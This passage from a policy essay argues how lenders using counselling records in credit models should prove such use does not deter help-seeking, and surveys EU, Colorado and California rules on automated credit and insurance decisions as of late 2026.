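The threshold for withdrawing a record should depend on the record's value and the harm done when people avoid help. Suppose a lender has 100,000 customers, of whom 2,000 see a counsellor each year, and the counselling is worth $1,500 to each of them. Using the counselling record saves the lender $300,000 a year in bad loans. If 200 of those customers stay away, they lose $300,000 in total, so a 10% fall in counselling cancels the gain. Since the lender receives the gain and the customers bear the loss, a regulator could reasonably set a lower threshold.

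The lender should have to show that the fall is smaller than the threshold. If it only had to withdraw the record after a statistically significant fall, it could keep using the record by running a study too small to detect one. Miller and Tucker's imprecise estimate for anti-discrimination laws shows that failing to find a significant effect can prove little.

With 50,000 customers in each group, the lender could measure the change in counselling to within about 9% either way. If it found no change, it could barely rule out a 10% fall. But chance alone would often produce an apparent fall of a few per cent, so a harmless model would pass only about six times in ten, and less often once the lender allowed for similarities between customers of the same branch. A small lender could hardly ever meet this standard. It could join a study with other lenders or do without the record, and doing without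 the record would probably cost less.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main new laws on automated credit and insurance decisions in the European Union, Colorado and California focus on documentation, notice and correction. None of the duties described here requires a company to measure whether its model deters people from seeking help.

The EU's AI Act classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk, along with risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the date when the rules for these systems begin to apply, after lawmakers postponed them. Developers will have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The act as adopted in 2024 also requires banks and insurers to assess how such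 systems affect fundamental rights before first using them. A careful company could include in that assessment people who avoid seeking help because of the system, but it could also comply without counting them.

Colorado's new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers lending and insurance. Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that banks must disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data the AI used to deny them a loan, and let them correct mistakes. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, says customers can correct factual errors but not opinions, predictions or scores. A borrower who did see a marriage counsellor therefore has nothing to correct. She will learn that the visit counted against her, and may warn her friends, but the right to correct will not make the bank ignore it. In this respect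 the law resembles the warning in Victoria, and it could increase avoidance unless banks stop using such records.

An earlier Colorado law, which never took effect, would have required risk-management programmes and annual impact assessments, and companies might have used these to look for avoidance. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reports that the new law drops both requirements. The state was still drafting the detailed rules in October, when Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply. A separate Colorado rule, Regulation 10-1-1, requires insurers that use outside consumer data and predictive models to guard against unfair discrimination, but an insurer could treat all racial groups alike and still discourage customers in every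 group from seeing a doctor.

California's rules begin on the same day. They cover lending but not insurance, and apply only when a system substantially replaces human judgement. Zweifel-Keegan explains that businesses must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a person with authority to overturn it. An appeal could help a borrower whose score fell because of counselling, since a human reviewer can ask why she went, as an FAA examiner can ask a pilot. But she must first apply, be refused and explain her private life to a stranger, and someone who fears that may avoid the counsellor.

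Europe's technical standards are the most likely way for a measurement requirement to enter the law soon. Companies that follow the official standards for high-risk systems are presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the AI Act. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one of these standards, on quality management, and were still working on the rest.
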